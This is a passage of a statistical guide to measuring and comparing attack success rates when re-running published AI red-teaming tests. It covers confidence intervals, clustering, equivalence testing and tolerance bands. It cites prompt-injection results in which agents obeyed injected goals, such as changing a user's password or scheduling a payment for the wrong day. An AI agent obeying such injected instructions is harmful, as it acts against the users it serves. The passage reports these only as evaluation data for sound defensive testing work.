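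The main simulation also favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. In simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage was still generally at least as good as the Wald interval's.

The Wilson interval is a sensible default for a success rate. Clopper–Pearson is preferable when the tester needs guaranteed coverage, for instance to support a claim that an attack's success rate is below some ceiling. A Bayesian interval suits a tester who has earlier evidence to include or who wants a probability for the underlying rate. For example, with 28 successes in 50 attempts and a uniform prior, the probability that the underlying rate exceeds 50% is about 80%. The Python library SciPy computes both the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, but it uses Clopper–Pearson unless the tester specifies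 Wilson.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook formula, with standard errors from the central limit theorem, for tests with many questions, and its examples have between 164 and 9,622. The two papers' advice differs less than their titles suggest, since Bowyer's team accepts the Wald interval for tests with thousands of questions. But there is no sharp threshold above which the Wald interval becomes safe, and the Wilson interval takes no extra effort to compute.

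### Zero successes

If an attack never succeeds, the measured rate is 0% and the Wald interval is 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval has an upper limit of z²/(n + z²), which is 7.1% for 0 of 50 and 3.7% for 0 of 100. If the true rate were 7.1%, about 2.5% of 50-request runs would still have no successes.

When a run has no successes, some authors instead use the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at 3/n, or 6% for 50 requests. This is a one-sided 95% limit, which allows a 5% chance that the limit falls below the true rate, while the two-sided interval allows 2.5%. Either is legitimate, but the tester should state which one was used. A run with no successes needs 381 requests to bring the two-sided Wilson upper limit below 1%.

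Zero and near-zero counts are now common because recent models resist many standard attacks. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for seven models on AgentDojo, the framework that CAISI used for its agent-hijacking tests. In the baseline condition, the injected instruction had one of AgentDojo's standard attacker goals, such as changing the user's password. Attack success rates ranged from 0.0% to 2.2% with one attempt and from 1.5% to 5.9% with three.

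The paper does not report the counts. Its percentages are consistent with roughly 122 to 137 injection positions per model, so the counts below are inferred and the intervals are approximate.

| Model | One-attempt ASR | Likely count | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 0 of about 135 | 0% to 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 1 of about 135 | 0.1% to 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 1 of about 135 | 0.1% to 4.1% |
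| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 1 of about 130 | 0.1% to 4.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 2 of about 135 | 0.4% to 5.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 2 of about 125 | 0.4% to 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 3 of about 135 | 0.8% to 6.3% |

The top and bottom rows of this table differ by three successes. If a re-run of the Claude Opus 5 test produced three successes instead of one, the rate would triple to 2.2%, which is still well inside the original interval.

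These intervals may still be too narrow. A trial here is one position where an agent reads untrusted text, and one AgentDojo task can contain several such positions. If an agent tends to obey or ignore injections throughout a task, the outcomes at those positions are not independent.

### Repeated responses and related requests

Suppose a tester draws ten responses to each of 100 requests, and half of the 1,000 responses succeed. Treating them as 1,000 independent trials gives a Wilson half-width of 3.1 percentage points. But if the attack has already succeeded nine times on a request, a tenth response to that request adds little information about how the attack would do on others.

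The *within-request correlation*, ρ, measures how alike responses to the same request are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between requests. At ρ = 0, repeated responses are as informative as new requests. At ρ = 1, every response to a given request has the same outcome, so the repeats add nothing. With B responses per request, clustering multiplies the variance of the overall rate by the *design effect*,

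1 + ρ(B − 1).

The *effective sample size* is the number of responses divided by the design effect. With ten responses per request and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 responses give about as much precision as 182 independent trials. The Wilson half-width at 50% is then 7.2 points, compared with 3.1 if all 1,000 responses were independent.

One response to each of the 100 requests would have given a half-width of 9.6 points, so the 900 extra responses narrowed it by only 2.4. More repeats could not bring it below 6.9 points, because the effective sample size can't exceed 100/ρ, or 200. Miller works out a similar case, with difficulty spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which corresponds to ρ = 1/3. Two responses per question cut the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five-ninths, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds.

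In the earlier invented set of 50 requests, 25 always succeed, 5 never do and 20 succeed 55% of the time. That set has a correlation of about 0.5, so that value is not extreme.

**Clustered standard errors.** The tester does not have to estimate ρ separately. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends comes straight from the labels:

SE = (1/n) √(Σ over clusters of (Σ within the cluster of (s − s̄))²).

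Here s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, s̄ is the overall rate, n is the total number of responses, and each request with its responses forms a cluster. Deviations in the same direction add up before the squaring, which is how the formula picks up the correlation. (Miller's version differs trivially, using n − 1 in one term.)

For example, suppose that 43 of the 100 requests succeed in nine of their ten attempts, 43 succeed in one, and 14 succeed in five. The total is 500 successes, and the estimated ρ is 0.50. The deviations from 50% sum to 9 − 5 = 4 for each request in the first group, −4 for each in the second, and 0 for each in the third. The squares of these sums add up to 86 × 16 = 1,376. Dividing the square root, 37.1, by the 1,000 trials gives a standard error of 3.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a half-width of 7.3 points, almost the same as the Wilson figure for 182 trials.

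Requests can also be related to each other, in which case each group of related requests is a cluster. In one of Miller's examples, a set of 250 mathematics questions translated into ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05. A jailbreak test that puts each request into several languages has the same structure as the mathematics set.

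For small samples, the plain ± interval around a clustered standard error has the same weaknesses as the Wald interval. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, neither the ordinary nor the clustered version reached its stated coverage. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate did so at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered data, and they did not test a Wilson interval adjusted for clustering.

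Anglin tested one adjustment on simulated text-classification data with several texts per person. It replaces n in the Wilson formula with the effective sample size multiplied by (1.96/t)², where t is the 97.5% point of Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. For 100 requests the factor is 0.98 and hardly matters, but for 20 it is 0.88. With this adjustment, the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals had coverage close to 95%. For 20 people with about 30 texts each, the Agresti–Coull interval contained the true value 94.7% of the time with the shrinkage and 93.0% without it.

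A third method, the **cluster bootstrap**, uses resampling. It also works for averages that have no simple formula, such as a K-attempt rate calculated from more than K responses.

1. Draw 100 requests at random from the 100 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the responses to each request drawn, and calculate the success rate.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
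4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting rates as the limits.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, August 2026) used both a cluster bootstrap and Wilson intervals on the same data. The paper studies strategic reasoning in games, not attacks, but its design resembles a repeated attack test. Each of four models played 20 repetitions of each combination of game, opponent level and information condition, for about 3,200 trials per model. The bootstrap resampled whole combinations. Its intervals for the individual models were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals, and its interval for the four models pooled was 7.6 times as wide.

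A ratio of 4.1 corresponds to a design effect of about 17, which reduces the effective sample size from 3,200 to around 190. With 20 repetitions per combination, the design effect can't exceed 20, so repetitions of the same combination must have given nearly the same result every time. Repeated jailbreak requests will often give less uniform results.

The bootstrap can be unreliable when there are few clusters or few successes. If no response succeeded, every resample also has a rate of zero, so the interval has zero width, as the Wald interval does. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, the cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage and fell below 90% with fewer than 20 people. Adding one artificial person with one success and one failure helped, as did resampling the texts within each person as well as the people. With only about three texts per person, however, resampling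 at both levels made the intervals wider than necessary.

In Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one of 14 scenarios, each attempted 200 times. A Wilson interval that treats the 2,800 attempts as independent runs from 0.3% to 0.9%. Accounting for clustering by scenario makes the standard error nearly four times as large, which reduces the effective sample size to about 200 and widens the interval to between 0.1% and 2.8%. Anthropic also reported the share of scenarios in which any attack succeeded, which was one of 14. For that rate, each scenario is a single trial, and the Wilson interval runs from 1.3% to 31.5%.

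Clustering can also be mild. On document-based tasks such as question answering, Gong and colleagues made three attempts at each of 1,399 tasks, with a different injected instruction each time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash followed about 6.0% of the standard injections, and at least one attempt succeeded on 15.5% of tasks. Those percentages imply about 252 successes spread over 217 tasks, so ρ is roughly 0.08 to 0.16. Allowing for this clustering would widen the interval by only 8% to 15%.

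When there are no successes, the data contain no information about ρ. A tester who gets 0 of 500 from ten responses to each of 50 requests, and who assumes the responses are independent, could report an upper limit of 0.8%. For a claim about new requests, using n = 50 and reporting 7.1% is safer.

### New requests or the same requests

All the clustering corrections so far assume that the tester wants to know how the attack would do on other requests of the same kind. Miller makes this explicit by treating the questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population". A tester who re-runs a published attack on the published requests may only want to know what rate the procedure gives on exactly those requests. Both runs use the same requests, so the choice of requests adds no uncertainty, and only the randomness of the responses needs to be counted.

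The invented run with 1,000 responses gives a different half-width for each question.

| What the interval is for | Source of uncertainty | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| The average rate on these 100 requests | Responses only | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 unrelated trials (wrong for both questions) | Binomial formula | 3.1 points |
| The average rate on new requests of the same kind | Requests and responses | 7.2 points |

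To calculate the first figure, the tester computes each request's success rate p̂ᵢ from its B responses. The standard error is √(Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/(B − 1)) divided by the number of requests. Requests that always succeed or always fail add nothing to the sum. Here the sum of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) is 11.24, so the standard error is √(11.24/9)/100, or 1.1 points.

For a fixed set of requests, the binomial interval is usually too wide because it also includes the variation from drawing new requests. The average of p(1 − p) over the requests is at most p(1 − p) at their average rate, and the two are equal only if every request is equally hard. In the invented set where 25 of 50 requests always succeed, response randomness gives a half-width of 8.7 points, while the binomial formula gives 12.4.

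With one response per request, as in the published 36 of 50, the tester cannot tell from the labels how much of the variance comes from differences between requests and how much from sampling the responses. The tester can report the Wilson interval and note that it is probably wider than a comparison on a fixed set of requests needs. If the new run draws at least two responses per request, the tester can separate the two sources of variance.

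Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove response noise, unless the model's behaviour at zero is the object of study. In his example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At a temperature of zero, each chance becomes either 0% or 100%. The response noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the chances run from one-third to 100% instead, the average score also shifts, from 67% to 75%. A re-run at zero would therefore give repeatable results but estimate a different rate from the published one.

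Benchmark authors usually write or select their requests rather than drawing them at random from a larger population. The wider interval for new requests therefore applies only if the same authors produce those requests in the same way, and it doesn't extend to kinds of harm that they left out.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

The AgentDojo results show how much a rate can change with the kind of attack. Besides the standard goals, Gong and colleagues tested injections that ask for something close to the user's own request but wrong, such as scheduling a payment for the wrong day. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded at 13.7% of positions, compared with 0.8% for the standard goals. The Wilson interval for the standard goals ends at about 4.2%, but it doesn't apply to a different set of attacker goals. The team also measured success differently, matching tool calls for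 the near-correct goals and inspecting the state of the environment for the standard ones.

The interval also doesn't account for judge error. In the document-based tasks, Claude Opus 5 followed about 0.8% of 4,197 standard injections, with a Wilson interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.1%. A judge with a 1% false positive rate could produce that entire measured rate.

Gong's team compared its judge with the majority vote of three people on 100 records of standard injections and found 91% agreement. The published agreement statistics imply that the judge and the majority both counted about 23 of these records as successes, but only about 1% of all standard injection attempts succeeded across the seven models. The audited records contained a much higher share of successes than the full data, so the 9% disagreement can't be used as an error rate for the 0.8% figure.

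A confidence interval may also not reflect differences in test conditions. The team left out any position that an agent did not read in a run without an attack, so each model's rate covers a slightly different set of positions. An interval computed from the remaining count does not account for this difference.

The tester should therefore report each rate with its count, the kind of interval, and any known mismatches with the original. For the invented re-run, the entry could read "56% (28 of 50 requests, one response each; 95% Wilson interval 42.3% to 68.8%, sampling error only; judge version differs from the original)."

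## Deciding whether two rates match

The tester has a published rate of 72% (36 of 50) and a re-run rate of 56% (28 of 50), each with its own interval. People commonly use one of three rules to compare two rates, and the rules disagree here. The third rule uses a *p-value*, the chance of a difference at least this large if the underlying rates were equal. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

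| Rule for a match | Applied to this pair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The two 95% intervals overlap | 58.3% to 82.5% and 42.3% to 68.8% overlap | Match |
| The new rate lies inside the published 95% interval | 56% is below 58.3% | No match |
| The difference is not significant | p is 0.096 | Match |

All three rules are faulty, and none of them takes account of how large a difference the tester would accept.

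### What is wrong with the common rules

Overlap between 95% confidence intervals is too lenient a test of whether two rates match. When two intervals of equal width just touch, the gap between the rates is 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 times the standard error of a single rate. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, so the gap is 2.77 standard errors of the difference, and p is about 0.006. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, rounds this to 0.01 and adds that the intervals can overlap by about half the length of one arm before p rises to 0.05. *Contrasting Diversity Values* reports a simulation in which 95% intervals from two samples of the same population overlapped 99.46% of the time. Imitating a 5% significance test required 84% intervals.

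In the invented case, the re-run's interval would still have overlapped the published one if its rate had been as low as 23 of 50 (46%), even though the two rates would then have differed by 26 points (p ≈ 0.008). Overlap is therefore poor evidence that two rates match, although a lack of overlap is strong evidence that they differ.

The second rule rejects too many faithful re-runs because the published interval accounts for error in the published rate but not in the new one. If both runs have the same number of requests and the same underlying rate, the new rate falls inside the published 95% interval only about 83% of the time, so the rule rejects about one faithful re-run in six. If the published run used 50 requests, the figure drops to about 74% for a re-run with 25 requests and rises to about 94% for one with 500.

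This rule is also easier to pass when the published evidence is weak. If the published 72% had come from 18 of 25 requests, its interval would run from 52.4% to 85.7%, and the re-run's 56% would pass. Researchers replicating experiments in other sciences have checked either the new estimate against the old interval or the old estimate against the new interval. Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025) point out in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* that such a check does not account for sampling error in both studies.

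The third rule treats a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence of a match. If the underlying rates really were 72% and 56%, two runs of 50 requests would show a significant difference only about 38% of the time. Smaller runs make a "match" even more likely, so a tester who wanted to report one could send very few requests. Results of 8 out of 10 and 4 out of 10 are 40 points apart, yet p is 0.07 by the usual test and 0.17 by Fisher's exact test. With 5,000 requests per run, by contrast, rates of 72% and 70% differ significantly (p is about 0.03), although few people would care about the gap.

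*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) checked whether compressed models perform as well as their originals. The study's registered plan states that "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

### An interval for the difference

A better starting point is a confidence interval for the difference between the two rates. In 1998, the statistician Robert Newcombe compared eleven ways of calculating one. According to the NCSS software manual *Two Proportions*, he recommended a method that uses the Wilson intervals of the two rates, which the tester already has.

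Take the difference as the re-run rate minus the published rate, or −16 points. The true difference would be lower than −16 if the re-run's underlying rate were below 56%, or the published run's above 72%. The lower limit therefore uses the distance from 56% down to its Wilson limit (13.7 points) and from 72% up to its Wilson limit (10.5 points). The two errors are independent and unlikely to be extreme together, so the method combines the distances by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root:

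lower limit = −16 − √(13.7² + 10.5²) = −16 − 17.3 = −33.3.

The upper limit uses the other two distances, from 56% up to 68.8% and from 72% down to 58.3%:

upper limit = −16 + √(12.8² + 13.7²) = −16 + 18.7 = +2.7.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −33 to +3 points. It includes zero, so the underlying rates may be equal, which is all the significance test showed. But it also includes a fall of 30 points, which is too large to count as a match.

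The overlap rule is so lenient because it is equivalent to adding the same distances directly, without squaring them. This gives a wider interval, from −40 to +10.5, and the two rates' intervals overlap exactly when it includes zero.

Other good methods exist. Krishnamoorthy and Zhang (2015) found that Newcombe's interval has similar coverage and precision to the Miettinen–Nurminen interval, which many statistical packages offer. Zhang, Gutiérrez Rojas and Cepeda Cuervo found that Bayesian intervals had the best coverage (*Confidence and Credibility Intervals for the Difference of Two Proportions*). PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* lists software for several methods and advises against the simple Wald interval.

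Newcombe's calculation assumes one outcome per request in each run. If the runs drew several responses per request, the tester has to either apply it to Wilson intervals widened for clustering or resample whole requests in both runs.

### The equivalence test

To declare a match, the tester needs a tolerance band fixed before the run. The examples below use ±10 points only to show the calculation.

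An ordinary significance test assumes that the two rates are equal and checks for evidence against that. An equivalence test assumes that they differ by at least 10 points, the width of the band on one side, and shows a match only if the data rule this out. The standard version is *two one-sided tests*, or TOST. One test checks whether the data rule out a re-run rate 10 or more points below the published one, and the other does the same for 10 or more points above. Both must be significant at the 5% level.

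Suppose two larger runs give 360 successes out of 500 (72%) and 350 out of 500 (70%). The difference is −2 points, with a standard error of 2.87. This difference is 8 points, or 2.79 standard errors, above the lower edge of the band (p = 0.003), and 12 points, or 4.18 standard errors, below the upper edge (p far below 0.001). Both tests succeed, so the rates match.

As a shortcut, the tester can calculate a 90% interval for the difference and declare a match if the whole interval lies inside the band, which gives practically the same answer. The level is 90% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error, and a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side. The chance of a false match stays at about 5% or less because the true difference can't be beyond both edges of the band at once.

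For 36 successes out of 50 in the published run and 28 out of 50 in the re-run, Newcombe's method with 90% Wilson intervals gives a difference of −30.7 to −0.2 points. Most of that interval is outside the 10-point band, so the tester can't declare a match. No other re-run result would have allowed one either, because two runs of 50 requests are too small to establish agreement within 10 points around this rate. Even if the re-run had also produced 36 successes, the 90% interval would have run from −14.6 to +14.6 points.

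### Four verdicts

A failed equivalence test doesn't show that the rates differ, just as a failed significance test doesn't show that they match. The tester should therefore compare the 90% interval with the band and check whether the 95% interval includes zero. The two checks give four possible verdicts, shown here with invented counts and a band of ±10 points.

| Verdict | Published | Re-run | 90% interval (points) | 95% interval (points) |
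|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 360 of 500 (72%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | −6.7 to +2.7 | −7.6 to +3.6 |
| Detectable difference within the band | 1,440 of 2,000 (72%) | 1,360 of 2,000 (68%) | −6.4 to −1.6 | −6.8 to −1.2 |
| Mismatch | 360 of 500 (72%) | 280 of 500 (56%) | −20.9 to −11.0 | −21.8 to −10.1 |
| Inconclusive | 36 of 50 (72%) | 28 of 50 (56%) | −30.7 to −0.2 | −33.3 to +2.7 |

In the first two rows, the 90% interval lies wholly inside the band. The 95% interval includes zero in the first row but not in the second. In the second row, the tester has therefore found a real difference, but it is too small to matter by the standard set beforehand. The rates mismatch only if the 90% interval lies wholly outside the band. If that interval crosses an edge of the band, the result is inconclusive.

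The last two rows have the same percentages, but one is a mismatch and the other is inconclusive because the number of requests differs. This is another reason to publish counts.

An inconclusive result may still include a clear difference. With 144 successes out of 200 in the original and 112 out of 200 in the re-run, the rates are again 72% and 56%, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −24 to −8 points. The tester can say that the re-run's rate is lower, but not that it is lower by more than 10 points. It is better to report both findings than only "inconclusive".

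*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a detectable difference within the band. NOLLI is a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, so the rates are the share of puzzles solved, not attack success. The team tested whether models do equally well in both languages on eight types of directly translated puzzle. It set a band of ±10 points in advance, the same tolerance it had used to sort puzzles into difficulty levels. For the 12 models that scored above 3% overall, the gap between English and Korean ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points, and all 12 passed the equivalence test.

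DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest gap, solving 49.5% of the 2,400 English puzzles and 44.5% of the 2,400 Korean ones. An ordinary significance test gives p of about 0.0005, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The 90% interval for the gap is roughly 2.6 to 7.4 points, well inside the band. Choi and colleagues can therefore conclude that the model does worse in Korean, but by less than the benchmark's steps in difficulty. With a band of ±5 points, the same data would have been inconclusive.

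Most comparisons have too few items to show either a match or a difference. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one benchmark, and tested them for equivalence within a band of ±2 points. Only 121 passed the equivalence test, and 390 showed a significant difference. About 11 did both, and 1,207 did neither. The collection is not a random sample, and benchmark accuracy may behave differently from attack success, but testers who use a narrow band can expect inconclusive results to be common.

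Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number the developers had measured rather than a limit they had set. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, but without a margin, readers can't judge them by the claimants' own standard.

A passed equivalence test shows equivalence only in the quantity measured. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, had professional translators rate documents translated by one system and documents stitched together from the output of several. The average scores were 86.11 and 86.93 out of 100, equivalent within a preset margin of ±3 points. Yet when raters saw matched passages side by side, they picked out the one by a single translator in 87.3% of trials,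 so they could see a difference that the scores didn't reflect. An ASR can also hide differences, for instance when two runs succeed equally often but on different requests.

### Comparing the runs request by request

If the authors have published the outcome for each request, the tester can look for such differences directly. Suppose the published run and the re-run used the same 50 requests, with these invented results:

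| | Re-run: success | Re-run: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Published: success | 26 | 10 |
| Published: failure | 2 | 12 |

The totals are still 36 and 28. The runs agree on 38 requests, so these don't contribute to the difference. On the other 12, the outcome changed from success to failure ten times and from failure to success twice. If the underlying rates were equal, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would be 3.9%. This calculation is the exact form of *McNemar's test*.

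The unpaired test gave p = 0.096 on the same totals. Pairing gives a smaller value here because it removes the variation from some requests being easier than others. The paired p-value would have been larger if more outcomes had changed while the totals stayed the same. For example, it would have been 0.12 with 14 changes in one direction and 6 in the other.

McNemar's test looks only for a difference, so failing it is no more proof of a match than failing any other significance test. To test for equivalence, the tester needs a paired interval. Let b be the number of requests that succeeded only in the published run, c the number that succeeded only in the re-run, and n the total. The difference is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

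SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 10, c = 2 and n = 50, the standard error is 6.5 points, compared with 9.5 for unpaired runs, and the 90% interval is −26.8 to −5.2. Pairing makes a doubtful difference detectable, but the verdict remains inconclusive because the interval still crosses the edge of the ±10 band. The formula is rough for runs this small, or when b and c are both close to zero, and Newcombe's interval for paired data is safer in those cases.

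If each run has several responses per request, the tester subtracts one run's success rate from the other's for each request, then averages the differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of requests.

Two faithful runs normally disagree on some requests. In the invented set where 25 requests always succeed, 5 never do and 20 succeed 55% of the time, they would disagree on about 10 of the 50. If a tester finds 10 changed outcomes, half from success to failure and half from failure to success, they have no reason to suspect a fault.

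In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those, individual answers had changed. In the most extreme case, on a set of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. A paired test correctly finds no difference in the rate, although about a third of the outcomes changed. An exact tie can easily arise by chance with only 198 questions, so this case illustrates how changes can cancel out but is not typical.

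Pairing requires the same requests in both runs, not just the same dataset name. Singh matched items only if the complete prompts were identical, and found public comparisons in which the two runs had no items in common. The tester usually won't have the per-item results that pairing needs. None of the 16 claims Singh checked came with them on the relevant tasks. When only totals are available, the tester has to use the unpaired interval, which will usually be wider than necessary if the runs shared their requests.

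### A fixed claim or an estimate

All the comparisons so far treat the published 72% as an estimate with its own sampling error. The tester could instead treat it as a fixed number, which can reverse the conclusion. The re-run's 28 successes out of 50 differ clearly from a fixed 72% (p of about 0.01), but not clearly from a 72% that was itself estimated from 50 requests (p = 0.096).

If a developer promises that an attack succeeds on no more than 5% of requests, the 5% is a fixed limit, so only the re-run's uncertainty counts. The number of requests in the developer's own tests doesn't matter, because the promise is about the system. A re-run with no successes in 50 requests would not confirm the promise, because its 95% Wilson interval extends to 7.1%.

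A published result of 36 of 50 is a measurement, and the underlying rate may not be exactly 72%. To test whether the two runs measured the same underlying rate, the tester has to account for the error in both results. Ignoring the error in the published figure would lead to too many reports of failed reproduction, for the same reason that the second of the common rules does.

If the published figure comes from 5,000 requests, its sampling error hardly matters, because it is only about ±1.2 points. If the figure comes from 50 requests, the error limits what any re-run can show. Even if a re-run had unlimited requests and found exactly 72%, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about −9 to +11 points, so the tester could not establish a match within ±10 points.

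### Criteria from other sciences

Psychologists, economists and biologists have faced the same problem when repeating published experiments, and they have not agreed on a solution. Heyard and colleagues found 50 measures of whether a result had held up, each suited to a different question. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) cites a project that applied thirteen measures to a single set of repeated studies and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A tester who picks the measure after seeing the data can therefore often get whichever result they prefer.

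**Prediction intervals.** A *prediction interval* gives the range in which a new result should fall if nothing but chance separates the two studies. It allows for sampling error in both. For two independent runs with a common underlying rate, an approximate 95% prediction interval for the new rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p̂ is the published rate and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of requests in the published run and the re-run. For a published 36 of 50 and a planned re-run of 50, it runs from 54.4% to 89.6%. The 28 successes in the re-run are just inside, and 27 would have been outside.

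Patil, Peng and Leek (2016), in *What should we expect when we replicate*, used this approach to reassess a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. News reports had focused on the finding that only 36% of the repeats were statistically significant, as the originals had been. An earlier version of the paper, *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science* (2015), calculated prediction intervals for 92 of the studies. Seventy of the new results fell inside their intervals, and two were above the upper limit. The paper gives the combined share as 77%, although 72 out of 92 is 78%. Even when the team simulated perfect repeats of 73 of the studies, assuming that every original effect was real and correctly measured, the share that reached significance varied from only 66% to 89%.

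The other 20 of the 92 results, about 22%, fell below their intervals, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance alone. So even the more favourable measure suggests that the original effects were exaggerated or that the studies differed in ways the intervals did not allow for.

A prediction interval is practical for planning a re-run because the tester can calculate it from only the original result and the two sample sizes, then publish it before sending any requests. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, derive versions of this interval that work with unequal sample sizes.

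As a test for a match, however, the prediction interval has the same weakness as non-significance. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* explains that a result outside the 95% prediction interval differs from the original at the 5% level. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* notes that the more uncertain the original finding is, the harder it is for a repeat to contradict it. If the published rate had been 18 of 25, the interval for a re-run of 50 would run from about 50% to 94%. A result inside that interval is compatible with the published rate, which is a weaker finding than a match.

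In 2015, the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn proposed the **small telescopes** criterion for effects that a small original study claimed to have detected. The first step is to find the effect size that the original study had only a one-in-three chance of detecting. If the repeat shows that the true effect is smaller than this, the effect may still exist, but the original study was too small to provide good evidence for it. The name compares such a study to a telescope too weak to show a planet that an astronomer reports seeing through it.

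For an attack, the natural effect to measure is the increase in success rate over the same requests sent without the attack. Suppose the published run also included 50 plain requests, of which 10 succeeded (20%). With two groups of 50, that run had a one-in-three chance of detecting an increase of about 13.5 points. If plain requests succeed equally often in the re-run, the attack's increase in the re-run is 36 points, far above that threshold. The re-run would therefore not count as a failure under Simonsohn's criterion, even though the attack's success rate was 16 points lower than published. The criterion suits a tester who wants to know whether an attack works at all, but it cannot establish that the published rate is accurate.

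**Bayesian comparison.** A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the difference between the underlying rates lies inside the band. If every rate from 0% to 100% is considered equally plausible beforehand for each run, results of 36 and 28 out of 50 give a probability of roughly 28% that the underlying rates are within 10 points of each other, and about 72% that the re-run's rate is more than 10 points lower. Many readers will find these probabilities easier to use than "inconclusive", though they describe the same uncertainty. They depend on the starting assumption, and with 50 requests a different one could change them noticeably. A tester who uses this method should fix both the starting assumption and the probability that counts as a match (95%, for example) in advance.

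Another Bayesian method uses the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the same counts, the hypothesis that both runs share one underlying rate predicts the data 1.1 times as well as the hypothesis that they have separate rates, so the data favour neither. This is more informative than a non-significant p-value, which doesn't distinguish evidence that the rates are equal from a lack of evidence.

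But this Bayes factor tests whether the rates are exactly equal, which the tester seldom needs to know. Two setups nearly always differ slightly, so with enough requests the Bayes factor will favour separate rates even if the gap is trivial. Alongi and colleagues make the same objection to most existing measures, and recommend reporting the probability that an effect lies in a range chosen for its practical importance. For an ASR, that range is the tolerance band, so the Bayesian version and the equivalence test both depend on the band the tester chooses.

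## Setting the tolerance band and the sample size before the run

A tester who picks the tolerance band after seeing the result can always choose one wide enough for the equivalence test to show a match, so the tester has to set the band before the run. The tester also has to set the number of requests beforehand, because a run that is too small can't show a match however closely the two rates agree.

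### Why the band comes first

In one of the invented pairs above, the re-run had 350 successes out of 500 and the published run had 360. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −6.7 to +2.7 points, so any band of ±7 points or wider gives a match. The small pair, with 28 and 36 successes out of 50, matches if the band is ±31 points. A tester who picks that band after seeing the result and reports "equivalent within 31 points" has only restated the interval, which is fine as a description but isn't a test. If the band is fixed at ±10 points before the run, a re-run whose underlying rate is 10 points too low passes no more than about 5% of the time, whereas it always passes if the band is fitted to the result.

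A small difference in the tolerance band can change the conclusion. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, compared the prediction loss of five versions of a language model that differ in how they route text among many small sub-networks. They tested all ten pairs for equivalence. Five pairs passed with a band of ±0.02, and all ten passed with ±0.03, the band used for the paper's main claim. The pair furthest apart only just passed, with a 90% interval for the difference in loss from −0.030 to −0.017.

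Ternovtsii and Bilak justify the 0.03 band by noting that it is more than twice the 0.013 difference between two training runs of the same version, and less than the 0.033 by which a more conventional router beat the best of the five. These are sensible reasons, but both numbers come from the same experiments. The team does not state that it fixed the band before seeing the results, so readers can't tell whether 0.03 was set in advance or chosen to fit them.

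The conventional router also shows the danger of a wide band. The 90% interval for its difference from the best of the five is −0.041 to −0.025. The team presents this as an example of a real difference, yet the router would count as equivalent with a band of ±0.05, the widest the team tried. With a band of ±0.03, the result would be "inconclusive" because the interval includes −0.03.

Fixing the band in advance only helps if the wording can be read in just one way. The plan for Singh's audit of compressed models set a band of ±2 points, then added "at the claim's own margin when it states one". None of the claims stated a margin, so Singh at first used the largest difference that each source had measured. This raised the number of claims resting on too few test items from one to five, later corrected to four. Ten days after that correction, Singh withdrew that reading, and the count went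 back to one.

A tester who derives the band from data can still test it on new data. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for their audit of judges after seeing some of their results and disclosed this. They then froze the thresholds and applied them to two later pairs of models.

### Repairs in one direction

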